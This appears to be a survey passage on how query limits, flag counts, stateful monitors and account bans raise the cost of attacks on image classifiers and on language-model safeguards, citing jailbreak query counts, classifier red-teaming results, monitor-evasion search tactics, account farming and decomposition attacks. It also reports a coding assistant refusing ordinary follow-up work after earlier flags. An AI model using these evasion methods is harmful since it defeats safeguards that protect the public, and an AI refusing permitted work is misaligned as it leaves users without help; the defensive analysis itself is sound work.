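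Chen and colleagues had expected that studying their monitor would take thousands of accounts, because the attacker would be banned each time they learned something about it. Blacklight's rejections also give the attacker information about the defence, but they cost almost nothing. Feng and colleagues put the extra query fees at between less than $1 and about $18 per adversarial example. One change that made Blacklight stricter raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack that Feng and colleagues tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

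Later defences look at the whole history of queries, whereas Blacklight checks only whether a new query is too close to an earlier one, and an attacker can learn to stay just outside that distance. Query Provenance Analysis links each new query to the most similar earlier one, so related queries gradually form a cluster. It then scores the cluster as a whole and uses a small neural network to classify whether its shape looks like an attack. Hundreds of queries spreading out from the same picture form a pattern even if no two of them are suspiciously close.

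Li, Zhang and colleagues report that the adaptive attacks of 2023 succeeded 4.08% of the time on average against their defence, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight. They also tested both defences on harmless queries, using frames from ordinary videos of faces, in which each picture closely resembles the last. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames and the new defence flagged 0.23%. Blacklight's earlier false-alarm rate of under 0.1% came from collections of mostly unrelated pictures, which are an easy test for a defence that looks for similar ones.

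The new defence examines a cluster only after it has grown to more than 15 queries, and it took about 20 queries to detect an attack, compared with about five for Blacklight. Two of the adaptive attacks succeeded 18% and 20% of the time on CIFAR-10, because some pictures needed fewer than ten queries. The low average success rate was also measured on attacks designed against the older kind of monitor. These attacks adjust to rejections, but nobody had designed them to disguise the shape of a whole cluster.

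Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, propose another way to avoid flagging harmless similar images. Their monitor collects runs of similar images and checks whether the classifier's confidence in the original label follows a trend. The researchers expect confidence to vary without a pattern across nearly identical stills from a security camera. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so confidence tends to drift. In a test with 100 attack sequences and 100 sequences of camera stills for each of two image sets, the monitor flagged every attack and none of the camera sequences. Blacklight also flagged every attack, but it flagged all 100 camera sequences in one set and 96 in the other.

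There is less evidence that this monitor withstands adaptive attacks. Lee and colleagues tried two of the 2023 attacks on 20 pictures from each set, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. Twenty failures out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The attacks also seem to have been weaker when Lee and colleagues ran them. Neither attack succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%.

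### Flagged queries cost more than others

All the budgets so far count every query equally. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for a filter whose job is to catch forbidden material. Someone who uploads a thousand holiday photographs attracts no attention, but someone who uploads ten pictures that the filter classes as nudity may lose the account. They therefore define the cost of an attack as

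cost = (total queries × c₀) + (flagged queries × c_flagged),

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flag.

Researchers used the published rules of social media sites to estimate how many unflagged queries an account could send for every flagged one. Facebook stopped users from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, yet it allowed 1,000 photographs in one album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. Their estimate was roughly 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged queries per flagged one.

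The existing attacks did poorly by this measure, since at least half of their queries were flagged. On ImageNet, where the researchers treated the picture's original label as the forbidden one, 3,843 of the Boundary attack's 4,555 queries were flagged, as were 953 of HopSkipJump's 1,752 and 244 of RayS's 328. Attackers who test points around a boundary will land on the wrong side of it about half the time.

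The researchers reduced the number of flags with an idea from a mathematical puzzle in which you have to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. With 1,000 floors, starting in the middle and halving the range each time takes the fewest drops, about ten, but breaks about five eggs. Going up one floor at a time from the bottom breaks only one egg but takes up to 1,000 drops. With two eggs, you can go up in large jumps until the first one breaks and then search the last gap floor by floor, which takes at most about 63 drops.

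A broken egg represents a flag, and the floors represent the steps between an image the filter accepts and one it blocks. The table gives ImageNet results for three attacks the researchers rebuilt to use searches that each risk one or two flags.

| Attack | Flags allowed per search | Change in flagged queries | Change in unflagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 1 | 2.4 times fewer | 3.4 times more |
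| RayS | 2 | 1.8 times fewer | 8% fewer |
| OPT | 1 | 7.3 times fewer | 352 times more |
| OPT | 2 | 4.1 times fewer | 4.6 times more |
| HopSkipJump | 1 | 1.6 times fewer | 1,419 times more |
| HopSkipJump | 2 | 1.3 times more | 30 times more |

Across all their tests, the new attacks cut flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. OPT's flags fell by the largest factor, from 4,975 to 686. RayS needed few extra queries to reduce its flags, and the version that allowed two flags per search did better on both flags and extra queries. The one-flag version of HopSkipJump avoided about 340 flags but added about 1.1 million other queries, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding one flag is worth roughly 3,300 ordinary queries to the attacker. The researchers estimated that value at 1,000 to 10,000 queries, so they left open whether such an attack would be worthwhile in practice.

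RayS was also tested on a commercial nudity detector, using 200 pictures. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The new version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. The detector's owner sells it as a checking service and doesn't punish flags. On a site that restricted accounts after seven flags, an attacker would have needed about 12 accounts with the new version, instead of 25 with the original. The altered pictures were visibly distorted, but their content was still recognisable.

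An operator who limits only flags lets the attacker replace them with ordinary queries, so it helps to limit both. If each account in the HopSkipJump example is allowed seven flags in total and 2,400 queries a day, the original attack would use up 137 accounts and the new version only 88. But those 88 accounts would need more than five days to send the extra queries, or nearly eight weeks if the operator cut the daily limit to 240. Few honest users would notice a limit of 240 uploads a day, whereas a much stricter limit on flags would catch people whose harmless pictures the filter had misjudged.

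Stateful monitors could make the trade even less attractive. They are designed to detect long series of nearly identical images, which an attack produces when it approaches the boundary in small steps. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't test their attacks against such monitors. An attack developed on a different model may need no queries to the target, which would avoid both problems.

### What changes when the input is text

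The monitors depend on the requirement that an altered picture stay close to the original, which forces the attacker to send similar queries. They don't protect against an attacker who will accept any misclassified picture. Chen and colleagues note that their classifier was wrong about 8% of the time, so such an attacker could expect to find an error after about 13 tries, without sending a run of similar queries.

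A jailbreaker doesn't have that constraint. The attack succeeds if the model gives the forbidden help, and a prompt can ask for it in a different language, at ten times the length or as a story. Two prompts with the same purpose may share almost no words, so a fingerprint of their characters won't connect them. A text monitor has to compare meaning instead, and similarity of meaning is much harder to define than distance between pixels.

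A small text experiment by Feng and colleagues shows why this freedom matters. An existing attack swapped words for synonyms to make a classifier misjudge film reviews. It succeeded on all 100 reviews when the classifier had no defence, and on none when they defended it with a version of Blacklight adapted to text. A first adaptive version of the attack, which changed about 20% of the words on average, brought the success rate back to 78%. Even that attack had to leave most of each review intact, whereas a jailbreaker doesn't have to preserve most of a prompt.

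Harmless prompts are also usually more alike than harmless photographs. People rephrase a question when the first answer disappoints them, and a company may send the same instructions thousands of times with a different customer's email attached. Blacklight's false alarms on video frames show that a similarity rule can flag repetitive but harmless queries.

The fact that flagged queries hurt an attacker more than unflagged ones carries over to language models more directly. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an attack that learns only from a filter's verdicts, as label-only attacks on images do. For such an attack, the number of flags may matter more than the number of queries.

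## How many queries does it take to defeat a language model's safeguards?

Published counts of the queries needed to defeat a language model's safeguards range from one to about 800,000. The number depends mostly on whether a separate filter guards the model and whether the attacker wants one answer or a universal jailbreak.

### Tens of queries against models without strong filters

In 2023, an automated attack could break several leading chatbots in a few dozen queries. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues) introduced PAIR, which uses one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes a prompt, then revises it based on the target's reply and a grader's verdict. The researchers ran 30 searches in parallel for each harmful request, with up to three rounds each, so no request took more than 90 queries. An older attack, GCG,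 needs a copy of the target model and used about 256,000 queries per request. On the open model Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time and GCG 56%.

The "twenty queries" of the title describes successful searches only. The last column below also counts the failures, at 90 queries each.

| Target | Requests broken, out of 100 | Queries per success, successful searches only | Queries per success, all searches |
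|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88 | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3 | 13.7 | about 2,900 |

Claude Instant was more than 20 times harder to break than GPT-4 when failures are included. It looks easier in the third column because that column leaves them out. Claude 2.1 didn't comply with any request.

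Attackers soon learned to send fewer prompts. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, which writes several variations of each prompt and discards the weak ones before the target sees them. TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% of the same requests with an average of 37.7. Without the discarding step, TAP needed nearly twice as many queries. The discarded prompts use some of the attacker's computing time, but they don't count toward a query limit because they never reach the service. TAP also needed fewer than 50 queries when Llama Guard, an early filter, screened the target's replies.

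Small models still take few queries to break. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), a newer attack succeeded on an average of 84.4% of requests to five open models within ten queries and 86.8% within 40. Cutting the limit from 40 queries to ten would therefore have lowered the average success rate by only 2.4 percentage points. Within ten queries, the attack also succeeded 66% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 78% on GPT-4.1 mini, two small commercial models.

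Most studies don't report results at several query budgets. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) criticizes the usual success rate for counting a success on the first query the same as one that uses the whole budget. It proposes a score that falls as an attack takes more steps. In its experiments, however, every successful attack scored at least 0.8 out of 1, so the score hardly separates fast attacks from slow ones. An operator choosing a query cap would learn more from success rates at each budget.

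### What the same attacks achieve in 2026

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran similar attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests that ranged from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child abuse. An uncensored open model wrote the adaptive attacks. Five models from different companies then graded each apparent success, which counted only if at least four rated the reply harmful.

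| Family of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The tests of repeated rewriting covered only part of the request list. The last row also counts each of six disguises as a separate attempt, whereas the first two rows count a whole search as one. Counted per request, the fixed disguises succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5, still far below the rates for the adaptive attacks.

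Each tree search could send at most about three dozen prompts, and each rewriting search could send at most 96. Attacks with budgets of this size succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 in 2023 but on fewer than 10% here, although the requests and graders were different.

About half of the tree search's successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first of its three rounds. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording with no feedback did almost as well as the full search. A cap on queries would do little to protect Fable 5.1, because the attacks that succeed often need only one query.

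These rates depend on how many judges must agree. For tree search and persuasion combined, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.76% under the four-judge rule. It would be 10.39% if one judge were enough and 1.37% if all five had to agree. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so comparing the two Fable models is less reliable than comparing attacks on the same model. The tests didn't include the extra filters and account monitoring that a company may use in production.

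Franco's results are compatible with those of Timm and colleagues, who found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. Franco counted single harmful answers across a wide range of topics, while Timm and colleagues looked for one prompt that would work across most of a dangerous field. A model can fail on one request in 20 even if no such prompt exists. The topic also matters. Tree search got harmful answers to 11.4% of cybersecurity requests on Opus 4.8 but only 0.6% on Fable 5.

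### The price of a universal jailbreak

When a model is weakly protected, even a universal jailbreak takes little searching to find. In the random search behind the $58 and $278 estimates by Timm and colleagues, 63 of 1,000 combinations were universal in at least one field on Grok 4.5, and 18 were on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an experienced tester chose 500 combinations, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. At that rate, at least one of the tester's first two candidates would usually work on Grok 4.5, and most of the queries would go into confirming it, for which Timm and colleagues allow 103.

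An attacker can also save money by first trying each candidate on eight requests and dropping the ones that fail. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this cuts the median cost across five fields from about $3,300 to $393.

The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they put the cost of finding one above $14,200 in each field. That figure is a statistical lower bound, so if a universal jailbreak exists among such combinations, an attacker would probably have to spend at least that much to find it. The bound applies only to static attacks, and an adaptive attacker might spend less.

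### Hundreds of thousands of queries against separate filters

Defeating a model's safeguards can take hundreds of thousands of queries when separate filters guard the model. Anthropic protects its chatbots with filter models called Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in the paper of the same name, describe two. One screens the prompt, and the other scores the reply as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway. The researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

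In a first trial, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to find one jailbreak that would make a prototype system answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, despite prizes of up to $15,000, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests. A later version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article about the same system, reports on a week-long public test in February 2025. Over about 3,700 combined hours, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team, had found a universal jailbreak.

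The 300,000 queries came from all participants combined, including those who failed, at an average of about 885 chats per person. The total is therefore not the number of queries one attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that allow a rough estimate of how many queries one person needed to find a serious vulnerability. The paper defines this as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to an older system, or one per 53,000. In 198,000 queries to the newest system, they found one, and no universal jailbreak. The tester who found it needed 30 hours, or roughly 3,400 queries at the test's average pace of about 114 an hour.

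The improvement between the two systems is less certain than the rates make it look. If the newest system were no better than the older one, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

Automated attackers can send far more queries than people can. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's automated search needed about 660,000 queries ($330) against one deployed classifier and 800,000 ($210) against another. The search could see only whether the filter blocked each query, and the test accounts were exempt from bans. The researchers recommend that companies monitor batches of queries for suspicious patterns, because judging each query alone is unlikely to stop such a search. The attack also required considerable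 skill. The institute says it took months to develop, and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help.

### Why stronger filters make limits more useful

At these prices, 20 queries cost a cent or less, so fees alone would hardly deter anyone. A daily limit would be a much greater obstacle. In the table, an account-day is one account used up to its limit for one day.

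| Queries needed | Limit of 100 a day | Limit of 1,000 a day | Limit of 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (tree search on GPT-4, 2023) | less than 1 account-day | less than 1 | less than 1 |
| 3,400 (estimate for one skilled tester) | 34 | 3.4 | less than 1 |
| 660,000 (automated search) | 6,600 | 660 | 66 |
| 800,000 (automated search) | 8,000 | 800 | 80 |

An attacker with one account and a limit of 100 queries a day would need 18 years to send 660,000 queries. Finishing in 30 days would take 220 accounts. If the limit were 10,000 a day, one account could finish in about nine and a half weeks.

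None of these limits would slow an attacker who needs 30 queries. A service could stop that attacker only with a limit so low that ordinary users would constantly hit it. A strong filter forces the attacker to send far more queries than most honest users would, so the service can set a limit that few honest users notice.

The filter's effectiveness also depends on the limit. Without limits or bans, 660,000 queries cost only $330. A cap on flagged queries per account could stop the search sooner than a daily limit on all queries. For example, if the filter flagged one query in ten and the service suspended accounts after 50 flags, the search would use up 1,320 accounts, however slowly it ran.

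Another of the institute's tests shows how much the quality of the filter matters. Davies and colleagues ran the same kind of search against a simple filter, a small general-purpose model with a short set of instructions. The search took 25,000 to 30,000 queries, even though the attacker again saw only whether the filter blocked each one. At 1,000 queries a day, that is at most 30 account-days, compared with 660 for the first deployed classifier.

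This protection covers only the subjects the filter screens, and companies have concentrated on weapons and computer intrusion. Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk summarised by FAR.AI, that a jailbreak took five hours of work for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. An attacker who wants help with a subject the filter doesn't screen may still need only tens of queries.

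### Revealing less after each query

A service can also slow an attacker's search by revealing less. The easiest step is to withhold the filter's confidence scores, which ordinary users don't need. Davies and colleagues note that most earlier automated attacks rely on scores, the model's internal workings or written feedback. A filter that returns only a verdict provides none of these. Hiding scores roughly tripled the number of queries the NES attack needed on small images, but Davies and colleagues show that verdicts alone are enough for an attacker who can collect several hundred thousand of them.

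Developers can also make refusals vaguer, for example by using a fixed message with no explanation. Franco's results give a rough idea of how much this could help, because the persuasion attack gets one try with no feedback, while tree search gets several tries and reads the replies. Tree search succeeded 12 times as often as the persuasion attack on Fable 5 and nearly three times as often on Opus 4.8, but only 1.15 times as often on Fable 5.1. Some of this advantage comes from having more tries, so vaguer refusals would remove only part of it.

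A service can't hide a successful attack from the attacker, who receives the answer, but the attacker may still find it hard to tell whether the answer is any good. Anthropic points out that participants in its public test learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone making a real weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out, which is much slower. The public test therefore made the search easier than it would be in practice.

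Delayed enforcement, which Chen and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, hides only which query caused a suspension. The attacker still sees which queries are blocked and can keep searching until suspended. The service could hide the blocks too only by letting some harmful answers through.

These defences also burden honest users. The newest Constitutional Classifiers flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial, which would be 5,000 queries a day on a service that handles ten million. Some of those will be harmless. A chemistry student who receives only a fixed refusal can't tell whether to rephrase the question, drop the subject or report a fault. If the student tries several rewordings, the account collects flags just as an attacker's would. A suspension days later is also harder to understand or appeal.

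Safeguards can also slow replies. Sharma and colleagues designed their output filter to work while the reply appears on screen, so users wouldn't have to wait. But the point where a reply breaks off could show an attacker roughly which words set off the filter. The service could hide this by holding each reply until the filter had read all of it, but users would wait longer.

Withholding scores is therefore worthwhile for almost any service. Vaguer refusals and delayed suspensions make more sense when limited to the few subjects where a single harmful answer could do great damage, because fewer honest users would be affected.

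### Spreading the cost of a search

An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak, so the average number of queries per answer falls as the number of answers grows. If the search for the jailbreak takes S queries and each later answer takes u queries, an attacker who collects m answers uses an average of S/m + u queries per answer. A search of 660,000 queries adds 66,000 queries per answer if the attacker wants ten answers, but only 66 if a group of people collects 10,000.

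Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, obtained 135 reusable prompts from one run of the automated search. These prompts got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers on three protected models. An operator who found and blocked one prompt would still face the other 134, unless the block also caught similar prompts.

Complicated jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, which used to give defenders some help, but this effect is shrinking as models improve. Across 28 jailbreaks, Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance on science tests, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it reasoned at full length. The prompts from the automated search reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%, so an attacker who reuses them loses very little answer quality.

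Query limits most hinder a lone attacker who wants only a few answers. Members of a group that shares one prompt can each stay far below any daily limit. The operator can raise the group's average number of queries per answer only by finding the prompt and blocking it before the group has used it much.

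## Whom does a limit count: the conversation, the account or the person?

An operator can count queries or flags by conversation, by account or by person, and the choice determines what an attacker must do to get a fresh allowance. Starting a new conversation is free. A new account may cost a few cents or many dollars, and posing as a new person may require someone else's identity documents. Mistakes do more damage when the count is harder to escape, because honest users can't escape it either.

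### Caps on a conversation

Microsoft introduced a well-known cap on conversations in February 2023, soon after it opened Bing's chatbot to early testers. Its blog post *The new Bing & Edge* announced a maximum of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft explained that very long chats could confuse the model, and didn't mention attackers. Its data showed that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft still raised the caps to 20 turns per session and 200 per day by 25 March, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

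A turn cap can stop a jailbreak that needs a long conversation. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions attacks that spread their objective over many turns. One is Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and moves gradually toward the forbidden one. If that takes eight turns, it fits within a cap of 20 but not a cap of five.

Many automated attacks can start each prompt in a new conversation. Tree search needed about 29 queries against GPT-4. Under Microsoft's original rule, an attacker could have sent each query in a separate conversation on the same day, and only the daily cap would have applied to the total.

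An operator can also end a session because its prompts were flagged, regardless of its length. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with data from an online game run by the security firm Lakera, in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Over about five weeks in late 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. Some levels had filters that blocked suspicious prompts, but a blocked player could try again.

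The researchers found that ending each session at its third flag would have stopped 75% of the attacks that no filter had caught. Most players who eventually found a prompt that fooled the filters had already been flagged for several failed attempts in the same session.

A real attacker would probably do better than the players, who faced no penalty for being flagged and so had no reason to avoid it. An attacker whose session ends can also open another.

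The harm to honest users is also uncertain. Pfister and colleagues wrote 60 harmless prompts meant to look suspicious, then drew from them at random to build sessions as long as the attackers'. Few real users would send only borderline prompts. But a real user whose question is blocked may rephrase it, and random draws don't reproduce that.

To choose the number of flags, Pfister and colleagues suggest maximizing a weighted score. With the measures they propose, it is

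score = (1 − λ) × (share of attackers stopped) + λ × (share of honest sessions completed),

where λ is the weight on honest users. Suppose a strict rule stops 75% of attackers and lets 60% of honest sessions finish, while a lenient rule stops 40% and lets 90% finish. With λ at 0.5, the strict rule wins by 0.675 to 0.65. With λ at 0.9, the lenient rule wins by 0.85 to 0.615. Honest sessions vastly outnumber attacks on most services, which is a reason to set λ high unless a single successful attack would be very harmful.

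Security researchers encountered something close to a one-flag rule in April 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, was refusing even simple follow-up messages if anything earlier in the conversation looked like a violation, so the researchers had to start a new session. This hurts an honest expert, who may lose hours of accumulated work, more than an attacker who sends single prompts and has nothing in the session worth keeping.

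### What the companies count in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all count violations by account or by customer, and all can suspend or close accounts.

| Company | What leads to action | What can follow | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API | Repeated high-risk requests | An error and a warning email, then loss of access, usually after seven days | The customer organisation, or each end user if the customer identifies them |
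| OpenAI, accounts | Violations, or attempts to bypass safeguards | Warning, temporary suspension, permanent closure | The account |
| Anthropic | Repeated violations | Warning, then a ban | The account; for API customers, all traffic on the API account |
| Google | Repeated confirmed violations | Limits on AI products or on the whole Google account | The account |

Other companies build a model into their products through its API, so a single API account can carry requests from thousands of people. If a tutoring website sends all its pupils' questions through one account, a pupil who keeps trying jailbreaks can trigger a limit that cuts off everyone else.

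OpenAI asks its customers to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stays the same for each end user, so that it can block one pupil without blocking the whole website. It also asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so the limit depends on the website's own registration checks. If the website accepts any email address, a blocked pupil can come back under a new identifier. OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to undo.

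OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar arrangement for models with strong hacking abilities. Suspicious activity above a threshold can temporarily cut off access for one end user, or for the whole organisation if it hasn't supplied identifiers. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds that cover their entire account. A user who breaks Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* risks losing a Google account that may hold years of email and photographs as well as a chatbot subscription. For programmers who use its Gemini models, Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists milder steps that can come before closure, including an email and temporary usage limits.

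None of these rules specifies how many flags an account may collect. Keeping the number secret makes it harder for attackers to stop just short of it, but honest users can't tell how close they are either. OpenAI does let people appeal warnings, suspensions and closures.

### What suspensions add to the price of an attack

An attacker who keeps losing accounts has to pay for new ones as well as for queries. If Q is the number of queries, q the price of a query, F the total number of flags, b the number of flags at which an account is suspended and c the price of an account, then

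total cost = Q·q + (F/b)·c.

The automated search by Davies and colleagues took about 660,000 queries at roughly $0.0005 each, or $330. If 100,000 of those queries were flagged and the service suspended each account at its third flag, the search would use up about 33,300 accounts. Those accounts would cost about $33,000 at $1 each and $667,000 at $20 each.

| Price of an account | Cost of accounts, 3 flags allowed | Cost of accounts, 30 flags allowed |
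|---|---|---|
| $0.08 | $2,700 | $270 |
| $0.30 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| $1 | $33,000 | $3,300 |
| $20 | $667,000 | $67,000 |

With three flags allowed, each account would last only about 20 queries, so a daily limit of 100 would rarely take effect. An attacker would spend more on accounts than on queries if each account cost more than one cent.

The 100,000 flags, the three-flag rule and the account prices are assumptions. The formula also assumes that suspensions are immediate, that the attacker pays full price for every account and that the search works as well across 33,300 accounts as it does on one. An attacker can also trigger fewer flags by making more ordinary queries. The image-classifier attacks that did this cut flags by a factor of up to 7.3, which would lower the bill here from $667,000 to about $91,000.

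For services that require phone verification, its price is a rough lower bound on c. Researchers at the University of Cambridge spent a year tracking websites that sell text-message verifications for fake accounts. *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (Min, 2025) gives a starting price of eight cents, and The Jerusalem Post reported that a throwaway number typically cost less than 30 cents. Verification was much more expensive in Japan and Australia, which the researchers attribute to SIM card prices and photo ID rules. A working AI account may also need a payment card or an identity check, so it can cost far more than the phone number.

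Attackers can sometimes buy access from a reseller instead of buying accounts themselves. Okta, a login security company, described a reseller operating in 2026 that bought accounts with promotional credits, pooled them and sold access to Claude models at 5% to 15% of the official price. At that discount, 660,000 queries would cost between $17 and $50. The reseller pays for replacement accounts and can spread the expense over all its customers. It might not notice a customer who needed 30 queries, though it would presumably drop one who caused it to lose 33,300 accounts.

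### How many harmless users would a three-flag rule suspend?

If a user sends n harmless queries and the filter wrongly flags each with probability f, the expected number of false flags is m = n·f. When flags are independent and f is small, the chance of collecting at least three is about

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2).

| Share of the user's harmless queries flagged | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
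|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.002% | 1.4% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 0.015% | 8% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 8% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The newest Constitutional Classifiers flagged 0.05% of production traffic. If all of those flags were mistakes and fell at random among a million users who sent 100 queries each, suspending users after three flags would affect about 20 people. If they each sent 1,000 queries, it would affect about 14,000.

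A legitimate user's risk of suspension depends heavily on whether old flags expire. At the 0.05% rate, someone who sends 1,000 queries a month has a 94% chance of collecting three flags within a year if flags never expire. If the count resets each month, the chance of suspension during the year is about 16%. Expiry also helps attackers, but they would have to wait a month for every two or three flags, which is too slow for someone who needs thousands.

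However, false flags aren't spread evenly across users. A filter for biological weapons is unlikely to flag a recipe, but it may well flag a virologist's question about how a virus spreads. Suppose the million users include 10,000 specialists who receive all the false flags. The overall false positive rate is still 0.05%, but the rate for specialists is 5%. After 100 queries each, about 8,800 specialists would have lost their accounts, compared with 20 people when the flags were spread evenly. An operator that looked only at the overall rate wouldn't see this difference.

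Retries can inflate a user's flag count. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises people with a permitted request to try again with a narrower scope if the answer doesn't appear. OpenAI also stresses that an extra check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule. If a service did count every block, a biologist who followed the advice to retry could collect three flags from one question. Counting several wordings of the same question as one flag would be fairer, but an attacker's rewordings would then also count as one.

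The companies exempt approved specialists from some of the blocks. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers of access for security work. An individual can apply for the lowest tier with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The next tier covers authorised attacks on computer systems and is open only to organisations, which must provide evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block some permitted work by approved users. OpenAI runs comparable programmes for security and the life sciences.

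A large security firm can easily gather that evidence, but it is harder for students and new researchers, who are also less likely to know whom to contact when an account is suspended by mistake.

### Tying the count to a person

An operator that wants a ban to last has to recognise the same person behind a new account. OpenAI says that a ban may extend to a user's other accounts and that it takes steps to stop new ones. However, paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the woman who killed eight people in a Canadian town in February 2026 had got round a ban with a second account. OpenAI discovered that account only after the police had named her. The ban had nothing to do with jailbreaks, but a banned jailbreaker could return in the same way.

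Identity checks make a second account much harder to get. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for a few uses, in which a user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a selfie. An outside company, Persona, holds the images. A lone attacker who uses their own passport has only one identity to use and knows that the operator can identify them. But the check also excludes people who have no accepted document or don't want to hand it over, and someone banned by mistake can't simply open another account.

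Even verified accounts can be bought. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* found a wholesaler of TikTok accounts that advertised some as having already passed China's real-name check. Identity checks raise c in the cost formula, especially for an attacker who has no access to such a market.

Well-funded attackers have already obtained accounts on the scale of the example above. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. Much of the access came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee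 that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions too.

The 16 million exchanges are about 24 times the 660,000 queries that the search needed, so neither a daily limit nor the supply of accounts would have stopped an attacker with these resources. The comparison is imperfect because people who copy a model mostly send prompts that look harmless, so each of their accounts can last for hundreds of exchanges, while a jailbreaker's might last for 20.

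Anthropic eventually connected the accounts using internet addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other data attached to the requests. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on. A more careful attacker might leave fewer of these links.

### What a service can't learn from its own records

Sun and colleagues studied an attacker whose accounts can't be linked. The attacker uses decomposition, splitting a forbidden task into parts that are each permitted and then combining the answers. For example, a model may refuse to write a harmful program but agree to write each of four ordinary functions that the program contains. Blocking any one function would stop the attacker, but it would also stop honest programmers who need the same function.

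Sun and colleagues imagine a defender that can read every past and present request and knows which requests the service can link by account, timing or network data. The defender has unlimited computing power and can recognise exactly what function each request would provide, but it doesn't know who combines the answers afterwards.

Suppose one account asks for function A, a second for B and a third for C. The accounts may belong to three strangers with separate projects, or to one attacker who will join the functions on their own computer. The service's records are identical in the two cases, so any rule based on those records must treat both cases the same way. A better classifier or a second model that summarised the requests wouldn't help, because both would use the same records.

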